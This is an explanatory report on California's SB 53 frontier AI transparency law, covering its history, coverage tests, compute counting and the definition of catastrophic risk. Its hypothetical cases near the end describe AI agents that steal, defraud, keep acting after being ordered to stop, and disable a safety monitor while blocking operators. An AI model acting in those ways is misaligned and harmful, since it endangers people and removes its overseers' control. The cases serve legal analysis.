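# Catastrophic risk assessment and disclosure under California's SB 53

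## What SB 53 is and how it became law

The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is a California law on the risk that the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models will contribute to mass casualties or enormous property damage. Most people call it SB 53, after its state Senate bill number. It requires the companies that build these models to publish how they assess and manage that risk, along with a report on each new model. They must also tell the state about serious incidents and dangers from models they use in-house. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Act on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026, with some provisions following later, according to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026).

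SB 53 was the first frontier AI law passed by a U.S. state. In *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law*, Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) attribute its importance to the fact that many leading AI companies are based in California. The state and the federal government are therefore the two jurisdictions best placed to regulate them, and the federal government had largely declined to act.

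The Act mostly requires disclosure rather than particular precautions. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) attributes this choice to an "evidence dilemma", in which writing rules too early may lock in the wrong measures but waiting too long may leave society exposed. Disclosure is a way to gather the evidence that later rules will need. The paper reports that by November 2026 the Act had inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

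### The technical vocabulary

The Act deals with foundation models. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the statute's definition of a foundation model as an AI model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output and adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks. The models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude fit that definition, but a spam filter does not.

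An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's permission, so the Act requires large developers to describe how they secure the weights of unreleased models.

Training takes a vast amount of arithmetic, called training compute, which is measured in operations. An operation is a single step, such as multiplying two numbers. (Most are "floating-point" operations, named after the format in which computers store fractions, hence the abbreviation FLOP.) The Act sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros. A computer performing a billion billion operations every second would take a little over three years to reach that total. The threshold applies to the total number of operations, not the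 number per second, and includes later rounds of training as well as the first.

A foundation model above the law's threshold for training compute is a frontier model, and anyone who has trained or started training one is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year, the developer is a large frontier developer and has considerably more obligations.

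Compute measures how much effort went into a model but is only a rough guide to what the model can do, so developers run capability evaluations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts, before or after deployment. For example, a test might have a model try to break into a practice computer network or answer questions from someone trying to grow a dangerous virus.

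The developer compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability it has set in advance at which it must do more. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer applies mitigations, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security around the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* describes such schemes as typically sets of if-then commitments. The Act calls the document that sets out the scheme a frontier AI framework. Test results usually appear separately in a system card, the developer's published account of a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards.

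All of this is meant to manage catastrophic risk. In brief, that is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must be of a kind the law lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon.

### From veto to signature

In California, the Senate and the Assembly must pass a bill in the same wording before the governor can sign or veto it. SB 53 was the second attempt at an AI safety law by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. His first bill, SB 1047, would have required safety measures and outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

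The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), quotes at length Newsom's message vetoing the earlier bill. Newsom feared that a law confined to the largest and most expensive models would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where the technology was heading. His first objection applies almost as well to SB 53, which also selects models by training compute. Unlike the earlier bill, however, SB 53 imposed lighter duties and drew on an expert report.

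Newsom had asked three people to lead that report: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their Working Group circulated a draft in March 2025 and finished the report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no side on any bill. It proposed an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies, which know most about their own models, disclose what they know and others can check it. It also recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluations and a system for reporting harmful events.

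Wiener introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025. Until July, the bill contained only whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), a record of the bill's progress, shows that the Senate passed it 37 to 0 on 28 May. The bill did not yet require disclosure, so the unanimous vote is little evidence of the senators' views on disclosure.

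Senator Scott Wiener added the disclosure duties to the bill on 8 July. In a press release the next day, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he linked them to the Working Group's recommendations and presented them as putting into law what leading developers had already promised voluntarily. The timing was favourable because the US Senate had just voted 99 to 1 to strip a federal budget bill of provisions that would have stopped states from regulating AI.

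The July text was stricter than the final one in several ways. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, also titled *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), describes a bill that covered every developer above the compute threshold, whatever its revenue. Developers would have had to publish their assessments of risk from internal use. Incident reports would have gone to the Attorney General, who could also have rewritten the definition of a covered developer by regulation. The committee then added requirements, including yearly outside audits from 2030 and a 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent threats. The committee also exempted developers with less than $100 million in annual revenue.

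Much of this went in the amendments of 5 September. When the bill came back to the committee, its staff listed what had changed since the committee last approved it, and attributed the narrowing to a wish to meet opponents' concerns:

- The maximum civil penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million.
- Assessments of risk from internal use moved out of public view. Developers would now send summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which must keep them confidential.
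- The revenue line for the full set of duties rose from $100 million to $500 million. Developers below it would publish only a short, general report on each model, though they would still have to report critical safety incidents and respect the whistleblower protections.
- The audits disappeared. So did the Attorney General's power to change definitions, and the whistleblower protections for contractors.

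Two changes instead broadened the bill. Developers with less than $100 million in revenue, which the committee's July version had exempted, now had some duties if their models crossed the compute threshold. The definition of catastrophic risk, which in July had required more than 100 casualties, now required more than 50.

The Assembly passed the amended bill by 59 votes to 7 on 12 September, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 29 to 8 the next day. The California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) gives the same Senate count. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September. The Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) cites the balance between safety and innovation and the federal government's failure to legislate as reasons for signing. The three leaders of the Working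 Group added that the Act "moves us towards" the principles in their report. Newsom called the law a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Their main argument, reprinted in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), was that AI companies were managing severe risks on their own, with no obligation to tell the public how or to report serious incidents. The University of California, the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and several dozen smaller organisations also registered support.

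Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was the first large AI company to back the bill, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*. In its endorsement of 8 September, Anthropic (2025) wrote that it would have preferred federal rules but that AI would advance before they arrived. Its letter to the Assembly committee gave a more commercial reason: without a common requirement, competition could push developers to cut back the safety work and disclosure they already did. Anthropic already published a safety framework and system cards, so the new duties would burden it less than they would a rival that published neither.

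GovTech counted Meta and OpenAI among the bill's largest and most vocal opponents. OpenAI publicly argued for one set of national rules instead of a patchwork of state ones. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed the bill unless the Legislature amended it. They objected mainly that it sorted developers by size, when a small company could build an equally dangerous model. The Working Group's report partly supported this objection, since it had cautioned against thresholds based on a company's general characteristics. But the groups overstated the point, because small companies above the compute threshold still have to publish a basic report and report incidents.

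The Chamber of Progress, another industry association, objected that the definition of catastrophic risk was vague and that the paperwork would divert effort from real harms. In its letter, it also opposed a threshold of $100 million in computing costs, which is not in the final bill. The committee's staff had warned that the September amendments came so late that some groups might not have updated their positions, so the published letters on both sides may address earlier versions of the bill.

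### The state bodies and the duties

Cal OES, the agency that coordinates the state's response to emergencies, receives the reports. Its page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* links to a portal where developers and members of the public can report critical safety incidents and large developers file their internal-use summaries. From 2027 the agency must also send the Legislature and the governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year on the incidents it has reviewed.

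California's Attorney General enforces the Act and is the only official who can sue for its civil penalties, which apply only to large frontier developers. The office also receives whistleblower reports and must produce an anonymised summary of them each year. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses estimated that this work would cost the Attorney General's department about $2 million a year for eight staff, though the estimate still included reviewing incident reports.

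By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the Department of Technology must recommend to the Legislature whether to update the definitions of frontier model, frontier developer and large frontier developer, but it cannot change the definitions itself.

The table lists developers' obligations, based on the statute's text in AGORA. "Covered employees" are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents.

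| Duty | Who owes it | To whom | When | Is the result public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish and follow a frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | The public | Continuously, with a review at least once a year | Yes, with redactions where necessary |
| Publish a changed framework and the reason for the change | Large frontier developers | The public | Within 30 days of a material change | Yes, with redactions where necessary |
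| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about a model, such as its intended uses | All frontier developers | The public | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified frontier model | Yes, with redactions where necessary |
| Add summaries of catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the part outside evaluators played | Large frontier developers | The public | In the same transparency report | Yes, with redactions where necessary |
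| Send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Large frontier developers | Cal OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer gives Cal OES in writing | No |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | Cal OES | Within 15 days of discovery | No, apart from anonymised, aggregated information in the yearly report |
| Disclose an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | All frontier developers | An appropriate authority, such as the police | Within 24 hours | The Act does not require publication |
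| Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its management | All frontier developers; for large ones, also about compliance with their framework | Everyone | At all times | Not applicable |
| Give notice of whistleblower rights, and refrain from retaliation | All frontier developers | Covered employees | Notice on permanent display, or in writing once a year | No |
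| Run an anonymous internal reporting channel | Large frontier developers | Covered employees | Continuously, with monthly updates to the person who reported | No |

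## Working out whether a developer and a model are covered

Section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code contains the Act's definitions. To apply them, a reader must find out whether a model is a foundation model, whether its training took more than 10^26 operations, who trained it, and how much revenue the developer and its affiliates had in the preceding calendar year. A company that has not trained, or started training, a model above the compute threshold has no duties under the Act, whatever its revenue. For a company that has, revenue affects only how many duties apply.

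### Foundation models

A foundation model must be general in its output and uses, so a chess engine is not one, however much computing went into it. Video generators are harder to classify because they learn from broad data but mainly produce video, and the Act does not explain how varied a model's output must be. The ambiguity had little practical importance as of mid-2025. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that estimates the compute behind AI models, judged that OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo 2 and Veo 3 probably took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Act's threshold. It found no audio, biology or game-playing models above 10^25.

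### Counting the operations

A common approximation needs only two figures. One is the number of parameters, another word for weights. The other is the number of tokens, the fragments of words on which the model trains. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. So:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

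Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, in which case the formula takes the "active" ones. Suppose a model has 4 × 10^11 active parameters (400 billion) and trains on 3 × 10^13 tokens (30 trillion):

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

That is 72% of the threshold, so this is not yet a frontier model. The developer then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. If this adds 4 × 10^25 operations, the total is:

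(7.2 × 10^25) + (4 × 10^25) = 1.12 × 10^26

The model is now a frontier model because the statute, as reproduced by AGORA, counts the computing power used in the original training run together with that used in later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. The statute gives no reason for this rule, but without it a developer could avoid the Act by splitting training into stages, and the count would omit much of the training that gives recent models their abilities. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws*, a speculative forum discussion, estimates that Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 underwent reinforcement learning on the same scale as their original training.

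Under this rule, a model can also start below the threshold and cross it through updates. If the developer in the example had released its model before the reinforcement learning, the Act would have covered the later version but not that release.

The Act does not specify which reinforcement learning operations count. A model has to generate its attempts before it can learn from them, and generating them does not change any parameters. Generating a token takes roughly two operations per parameter and learning from it takes roughly six, so generation accounts for about a quarter of the 4 × 10^25 operations. Leaving it out would reduce the total to about 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold.

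The Act does not mention experiments on other models, and the most natural reading of "original training run" excludes them. The exclusion is significant because final training runs make up a small share of developers' spending on research compute, according to Epoch AI.

#### Small models distilled from large ones

In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. For example, a small model with 2 × 10^10 parameters might learn from 10^13 tokens written by the large model in the example above. Training the small model takes 1.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating the tokens takes another 8 × 10^24. The total is less than a tenth of the threshold, so the small model could be a frontier model only if the large model's own training counted too.

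The Act does not mention distillation. The better reading is that the large model's training does not count, because the small model is a new model rather than a modification of "a preceding foundation model". The answer might change if the developer made the small model by cutting parts out of the large one and training what was left, since that looks much more like a modification.

The Legislature knowingly excluded models below the compute threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed this exclusion among the September 2025 amendments. The Legislature also acknowledged in the Act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models that are behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law.

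Even now, a model below the compute threshold is not necessarily safe. Singer and Phillips-Robins noted in October 2025 that the latest models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, fell below it. But US government testers had found these models far easier to hijack, or to prompt into breaking their safety rules, than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who trained the model

A person who starts training a frontier model is a frontier developer if they have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. The Act can therefore apply from the first day of a training run, long before the developer releases anything.

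Suppose a laboratory plans a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations and abandons it after 3 × 10^25. No frontier model exists, because the training never passed 10^26 operations, but the laboratory became a frontier developer when it started the run. The Act has no rule on whether it stops being one after abandoning the run. If the laboratory had planned only 8 × 10^25 operations, it would never have become a frontier developer, even if the two runs were indistinguishable through the first 3 × 10^25. An outsider would need to see the laboratory's internal plans to know which run it had started.

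#### Fine-tuning someone else's model

Some developers publish their models' weights, and other companies then train the models further. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another uses 2 × 10^25 operations to train it further. The resulting model appears to be a frontier model, because the compute rule adds later changes to the original run, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26 operations. But the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing power "the person has used", and neither company used 10^26 operations. Read literally, the Act gives nobody any duties for this model, because it has no frontier developer.

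It is more plausible that each company answers only for the computing it used itself, though this leaves a loophole for a wealthy company that builds on someone else's large model. The compute rule does not require the preceding model to be the developer's own, so it could also be read to assign the whole total to whoever makes the last changes. But then anyone who spent a few hundred dollars adapting an open model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations would become a frontier developer, and would have to publish a transparency report and report incidents. The Legislature said in its findings that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which favors the first reading.

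#### Developers outside California

None of the definitions mentions where a developer has its headquarters, trains its models or earns its revenue. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe the transparency report as required when a developer releases a model in California, but the statute's provision on those reports does not limit the requirement to releases in California.

California courts generally presume that a state law does not govern conduct wholly outside the state. A developer in Texas or Beijing is therefore much more likely to be covered if it sells access to Californians than if it neither operates in California nor offers its model there. The Act does not specify how much contact with the state is enough.

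### The revenue test

The $500 million threshold applies to the combined gross revenue of a developer and its affiliates. Gross revenue is income before costs, so a developer that loses money can still exceed the threshold. An affiliate is any person that controls the developer, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it, directly or through other companies.

If a laboratory has $200 million in revenue and its controlling parent has $5 billion, their combined revenue is $5.2 billion, so the laboratory counts as large. It would count as large even with no revenue of its own. An investor with a minority stake and no control is not an affiliate. However, the Act does not define control or give a percentage of shares, which could matter for a small laboratory with one dominant investor.

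The test uses revenue from the previous calendar year. A frontier developer with revenue of $300 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026 has only the lighter duties throughout 2026 and becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2027. The Act provides no grace period, so the developer should have its frontier AI framework ready by then. If its revenue fell to $400 million in 2027, it would return to the lighter duties in 2028.

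Acquisitions are less clear, because the Act does not specify when a company must be an affiliate for its revenue to count. If a company with $5 billion in revenue buys a small laboratory in the middle of a year, it becomes the laboratory's affiliate then, but it was not one in the year whose revenue counts.

### Which developers appear to be covered

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now called SpaceXAI) appear to be covered. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* identifies the same five developers as the frontier of AI compute in late 2025. The evidence of coverage is much better for some of them than for others.

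Anthropic and OpenAI have effectively said that they are covered. In *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025), Anthropic names its Frontier Compliance Framework as the document it will use to comply. OpenAI identifies its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its frontier AI framework under the Act. Only large frontier developers must publish such a framework, so both companies evidently accept that they also meet the revenue test.

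The compute evidence is strongest for xAI. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 4.6 × 10^26 operations to train Grok-3. It classes this estimate as high-precision and believes Grok-3 was the first model to pass 10^26. SpaceX's revenue now also counts towards xAI's total.

Google's documents are less direct. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines frontier models by their capabilities relative to Google's other models, not by compute. In *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI observes that Google, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, has not introduced a separate compliance framework. But the forum discussion mentioned above puts Gemini 3 Pro at 10 to 25 times the compute of OpenAI's original GPT-4. Using Epoch AI's figure of 2.1 × 10^25 for GPT-4, that is 2.1 × 10^26 to 5.3 × 10^26.

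Meta's coverage is the least certain of the five. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) announced a new safety framework and a risk report on its Muse Spark model, but did not mention the Act or training compute. The best public estimate of training compute for an earlier Meta model, Llama 4 Behemoth, is below the 10^26 threshold. But that estimate dates from 2025, and Epoch AI reports that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so Meta has very likely passed the threshold by now.

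| Developer | Its own documents | Compute estimates (operations) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Names a compliance framework for the Act | Claude Opus 4: 1.5 × 10^26, speculative (Epoch AI) | Covered, large |
| OpenAI | Names a framework under the Act | GPT-4.5: 6.4 × 10^25 (Epoch AI); recent models above 10^26 by October 2025 (Singer and Phillips-Robins) | Covered, large |
| xAI (SpaceXAI) | Has a published safety framework | Grok-3: 4.6 × 10^26; Grok 4: about 5 × 10^26 (Epoch AI) | Almost certainly covered, large |
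| Google DeepMind | General safety framework, no separate compliance document | Gemini 3 Pro: 2.1–5.3 × 10^26, speculative | Very likely covered, large |
| Meta | Safety framework and a report on Muse Spark | Llama 4 Behemoth: 5.2 × 10^25, preliminary (Epoch AI) | Probably covered, large |

Having a published safety framework does not show that a developer is covered. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published safety policies, including Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA, Cohere and the South Korean company Naver. Companies began publishing these policies voluntarily in 2023, two years before the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that all five developers in the table published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. The timing suggests they were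 preparing for the new laws, but it does not show which models they think are above the threshold.

### How far an outsider can check

Revenue is fairly easy to check for publicly traded companies because they publish accounts. Compute is much harder to check because the Act does not require developers to publish it, even in the transparency report.

Epoch AI therefore has to estimate a model's training compute. When a developer discloses enough, Epoch AI uses the number of parameters and tokens, or the number of chips and the length of training. For example, 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, running at 40% of capacity, would reach 10^26 operations in about 29 days.

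For developers that disclose less, Epoch AI infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests. When it checked this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. With an error of that size, a model estimated at 7.2 × 10^25 could have used anywhere from 3.3 × 10^25 to 1.6 × 10^26, so the estimate could not settle whether the model was covered. The Grok-3 estimate is much safer to rely on because it is based on hardware, training time and company statements, and the model would be above the threshold even if the estimate were four times too high.

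Test scores are least useful for reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which raise their scores by doing extra computing while they answer. Their scores therefore reflect more than training, so Epoch AI does not use them to estimate training compute. A model's apparent ability is not a good guide to its training compute either. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

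Public estimates also lag behind the models. Epoch AI still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, while *Model Size Scaling in 2023-2031*, a speculative forum post, puts Anthropic's Mythos 5 at about 1.3 × 10^27, or 13 times the threshold. The exact number hardly matters for the largest developers, but it will matter more for smaller ones as they approach the threshold. Epoch AI has projected that about 30 models will be above it by the start of 2027. In November 2026, Singer, Bateman and colleagues still listed the question of which companies the Act should cover as one of California's open choices. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year, it must consider whether anyone other than the developer can verify who is covered.

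## Working out which risks count as catastrophic

Most of a covered developer's duties concern catastrophic risk, so the definition of that term largely determines what its framework, assessments and reports must address. In the statute's text, reproduced by AGORA, a risk counts as catastrophic only if it meets all of these conditions:

- The risk is foreseeable and material.
- The developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model would materially contribute to the harm.
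- More than 50 people would die or be seriously injured, or the cost of damaged and lost property would exceed $1 billion.
- The harm would arise from a single incident.
- In that incident, the model would do at least one of three things:
  - give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
  - carry out a cyberattack, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
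  - evade the control of its developer or user

The July 2025 draft was broader in most respects, although its casualty threshold was twice as high. The table compares the two versions, using the July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

| Element | July 2025 draft | Enacted text |
|---|---|---|
| Casualties | More than 100 | More than 50 |
| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property" | Over $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, ignoring lost equity value |
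| Event | A single incident, scheme or course of conduct | A single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Conducting one or assisting in one | Carrying one out with no meaningful human oversight |
| Other crimes | Extortion, theft, or a serious or violent felony, with limited human intervention | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, with no meaningful human oversight |
| Publicly available information | Not excluded | Excluded |

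Apart from the casualty figure, the changes removed whole types of event, including attacks in which a model merely helps a human hacker.

In September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff justified including the three kinds of conduct on the basis of "marginal risk", the danger AI models add beyond what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The Working Group had recommended this test. The staff argued that each kind of conduct had previously required expert knowledge. This is convincing for engineered pathogens and large cyberattacks but less so for theft or assault, which never required an expert. The new risk with those crimes is that a machine could commit them with nobody in charge.

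### What the conditions mean

A developer may have to manage and report a catastrophic risk even if nobody ever gets hurt. The risk can arise at any point in a model's life. It can arise during storage, because thieves could copy the weights from the developer's servers, and during use, even if the developer runs the model only in-house.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough to cross the threshold. The Act does not define "serious injury". If a gas leak put 40 people in intensive care and 30 others in hospital for one night, lawyers could disagree about whether it crossed the threshold.

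Property can be tangible or intangible, so a bank balance counts as well as a building. It is less clear whether "loss of property" includes the income a business loses while its computers are down, which could be most of the cost of a large ransomware attack.

According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a 2011 US government risk assessment also used a $1 billion threshold, though there is no sign that California copied it. The assessment classed a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in economic losses, or about $1.4 billion after adjusting for inflation. The Act does not adjust its threshold for inflation, so it will gradually fall in real terms.

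A developer's activity can "materially contribute" to a disaster without being its main cause. This threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), which defined catastrophic risk as devastation that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. The policy's examples were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Shortly before the bill passed, *What is the worst-case scenario for AI?* (2025) pointed out that courts would have to decide how to determine fault in practice.

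### What the definition excludes

The Act does not count a risk as catastrophic if it comes from information that a model outputs and the public can get that information in "a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore use a library book, but not a rival's chatbot, to show that the exclusion applies.

The definition also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the military used a frontier model in a lawful operation that killed 60 people, the risk of those deaths would not count. Luskin (2025) objects in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that lawful federal activity can still be deadly, citing the atomic bomb tests in Nevada. But the developer would still have to consider other risks from the same model, such as the risk that criminals might steal it.

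The law also excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to it. This mostly repeats the main definition. For instance, if ordinary malware shut down a hospital and a model had only translated the ransom note, the model's developer would not have materially contributed to any resulting patient deaths.

Finally, a fall in the value of equity, such as company shares, does not count as property damage. Suppose a cyberattack destroys $400 million of equipment and the victim's market value drops by $3 billion. Only the $400 million counts, so the damage is below the threshold.

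### Six hypothetical cases

Assume in each case that the developer could foresee the event and that the risk was large enough to be material.

#### A criminal attacks a power grid

In a hypothetical case, a criminal uses a model to plan a cyberattack on a regional power grid and directs the model through every step. The attack causes a blackout in which 120 hospital patients die. The death toll meets the Act's threshold, and the model's help was probably material, but the risk is probably not catastrophic under the Act because a human supervised the attack. The July draft would have covered this case because the model assisted in a cyberattack and more than 100 people died.

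The answer changes if the criminal gives an AI agent the target and walks away. Lawyers could disagree about the cases in between, such as a criminal who checks on the agent once a day, and about whose oversight counts. The Act requires courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, so a lawyer could argue that oversight is "meaningful" only if it might prevent harm, which would exclude the attacker's own. However, the Legislature removed the words about assisting in a cyberattack, and this argument would largely restore their effect.

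If the criminal had tricked the model into ignoring its safety rules, it would be more accurate to say that the criminal had evaded the developer's control, though a lawyer might argue that the model had.

#### An agent steals $1.2 billion

An investment firm leaves a trading agent unsupervised. The agent breaks into a cryptocurrency exchange and transfers $1.2 billion to accounts it controls. This is the clearest case of the six, since the agent acted alone, committed both a cyberattack and what would be theft if a person did it, and took more than $1 billion in a single incident.

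The amount of the loss is the most likely point of dispute. If the exchange recovers $300 million a week later, its final loss is $900 million, and the Act does not specify whether to use that figure or the original $1.2 billion. Intent could also matter if the agent had moved the money without hacking anything. Theft requires an intent to steal, and the Act does not explain what intent to attribute to the hypothetical human who stands in for the agent.

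#### Many small frauds add up to $2 billion

If an unsupervised agent sent fake invoices to 200,000 small businesses over six months and collected $10,000 from each, the losses would total $2 billion. The Act's list of crimes includes theft by false pretense, so whether this risk counts as catastrophic depends on whether the thefts are a single incident.

Insurance offers an argument for counting the harm caused by one agent following one plan as a single incident. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) describes policies that limit the payout for a single underlying error. If a data breach affects 100,000 customers and they file 50 lawsuits, the insurer treats the breach as one occurrence.

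But the Legislature removed the words "scheme, or course of conduct" from the July draft, and those words describe these frauds almost exactly, so the frauds probably fall outside the definition. The argument for a single incident would be much stronger if the agent had taken all the money in an hour through a flaw in one payment system.

#### A model repeats weapons advice from textbooks

If someone asks a model how to make a chemical weapon and the model repeats material from published textbooks, the risk does not count as catastrophic, because SB 53 excludes risks from publicly available information.

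Suppose the model combines facts from dozens of papers, adapts them to the user's equipment and explains why an earlier attempt failed. Every fact may be public, but nobody could find the advice published in a similar form. The exclusion probably does not apply, because the committee's staff gave this ability to synthesise information and guide a user as a reason for including weapons. They also cited a classroom exercise at MIT in which students used chatbots to identify four potential pandemic pathogens within an hour, though the exercise did not show whether the students could have made anything with that information. Lawyers could still argue about how much a model must add before its advice is no longer "substantially similar" to the published sources.

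#### A campaign manipulates voters

A political group might use a model to run millions of fake social media accounts and swing a national election. This would be serious, but manipulation is not one of the listed kinds of conduct, and the campaign would not have killed anyone or destroyed property.

Even if riots followed and 60 people died, the model would still need to have done something on the list. If it kept posting after the group ordered it to stop, a lawyer might argue that it had evaded control. The dispute would then be about whether those later posts materially contributed to the deaths.

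#### An agent disables a safety monitor

A company puts an agent in charge of the cooling system at a chemical plant. The agent turns off a safety monitor that is slowing it down and blocks the operators' attempts to stop it. The plant explodes, seriously injuring 70 people. This counts as catastrophic because the agent evaded its user's control, and nobody has to show that it committed a crime.

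The same explosion would not count if the agent had merely misread a temperature sensor. Evasion can be hard to distinguish from malfunction, since a crashed program also ignores commands. The Act does not specify whether evasion must be deliberate, or how to tell whether a model acted deliberately.

### How likely a risk must be

The Act gives no probability at which a risk becomes material, no period over which to measure it and no method for estimating it. Suppose one model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of contributing to an attack that kills 10,000 people, and another has a 1 in 10 chance each year of contributing to one that kills 60. The expected number of deaths a year is one for the first model and six for the second. A developer could reasonably call both risks material, but the Act does not settle whether a very large harm can make a very unlikely risk material.

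There is no standard method for assessing these risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names SB 53 among the frameworks that leave the details of risk assessment largely undefined, and reports that experts do not agree on the state of the art. Nuclear engineers can break a reactor accident into smaller failures and estimate the probability of each. This is much harder for a general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance all the ways it might fail or be used.

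Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose estimating expected harm. For each way of attacking, they use the formula:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have happened without AI and add up the results. Suppose AI leads to 10,000 extra cyberattacks a year, a tenth of them succeed and each success costs $2 million. The added harm is $2 billion a year, but no single attack causes close to $1 billion in damage, so this is not a catastrophic risk under the Act. A 1% yearly chance of one autonomous attack costing $5 billion has an expected cost of only $50 million a year, but it would be a catastrophic risk if 1% is material.

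Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough benchmark. On their central assumptions, a model with the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add less than $1 billion a year in harm only if safeguards cut exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access. That implies about $67 billion a year in added harm with public access. The estimate is a reason to take the risk seriously, but the researchers chose many of the inputs themselves and call the results illustrative. Because it is an annual total, it also can't establish how likely a single billion-dollar incident is.

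### How developers turn the definition into thresholds

Developers mostly avoid estimating probabilities by relying on capability thresholds. They start with a type of disaster, work out what help an attacker would need or what a model would have to do alone, and test the model for that ability. For example, a threshold might be the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon.

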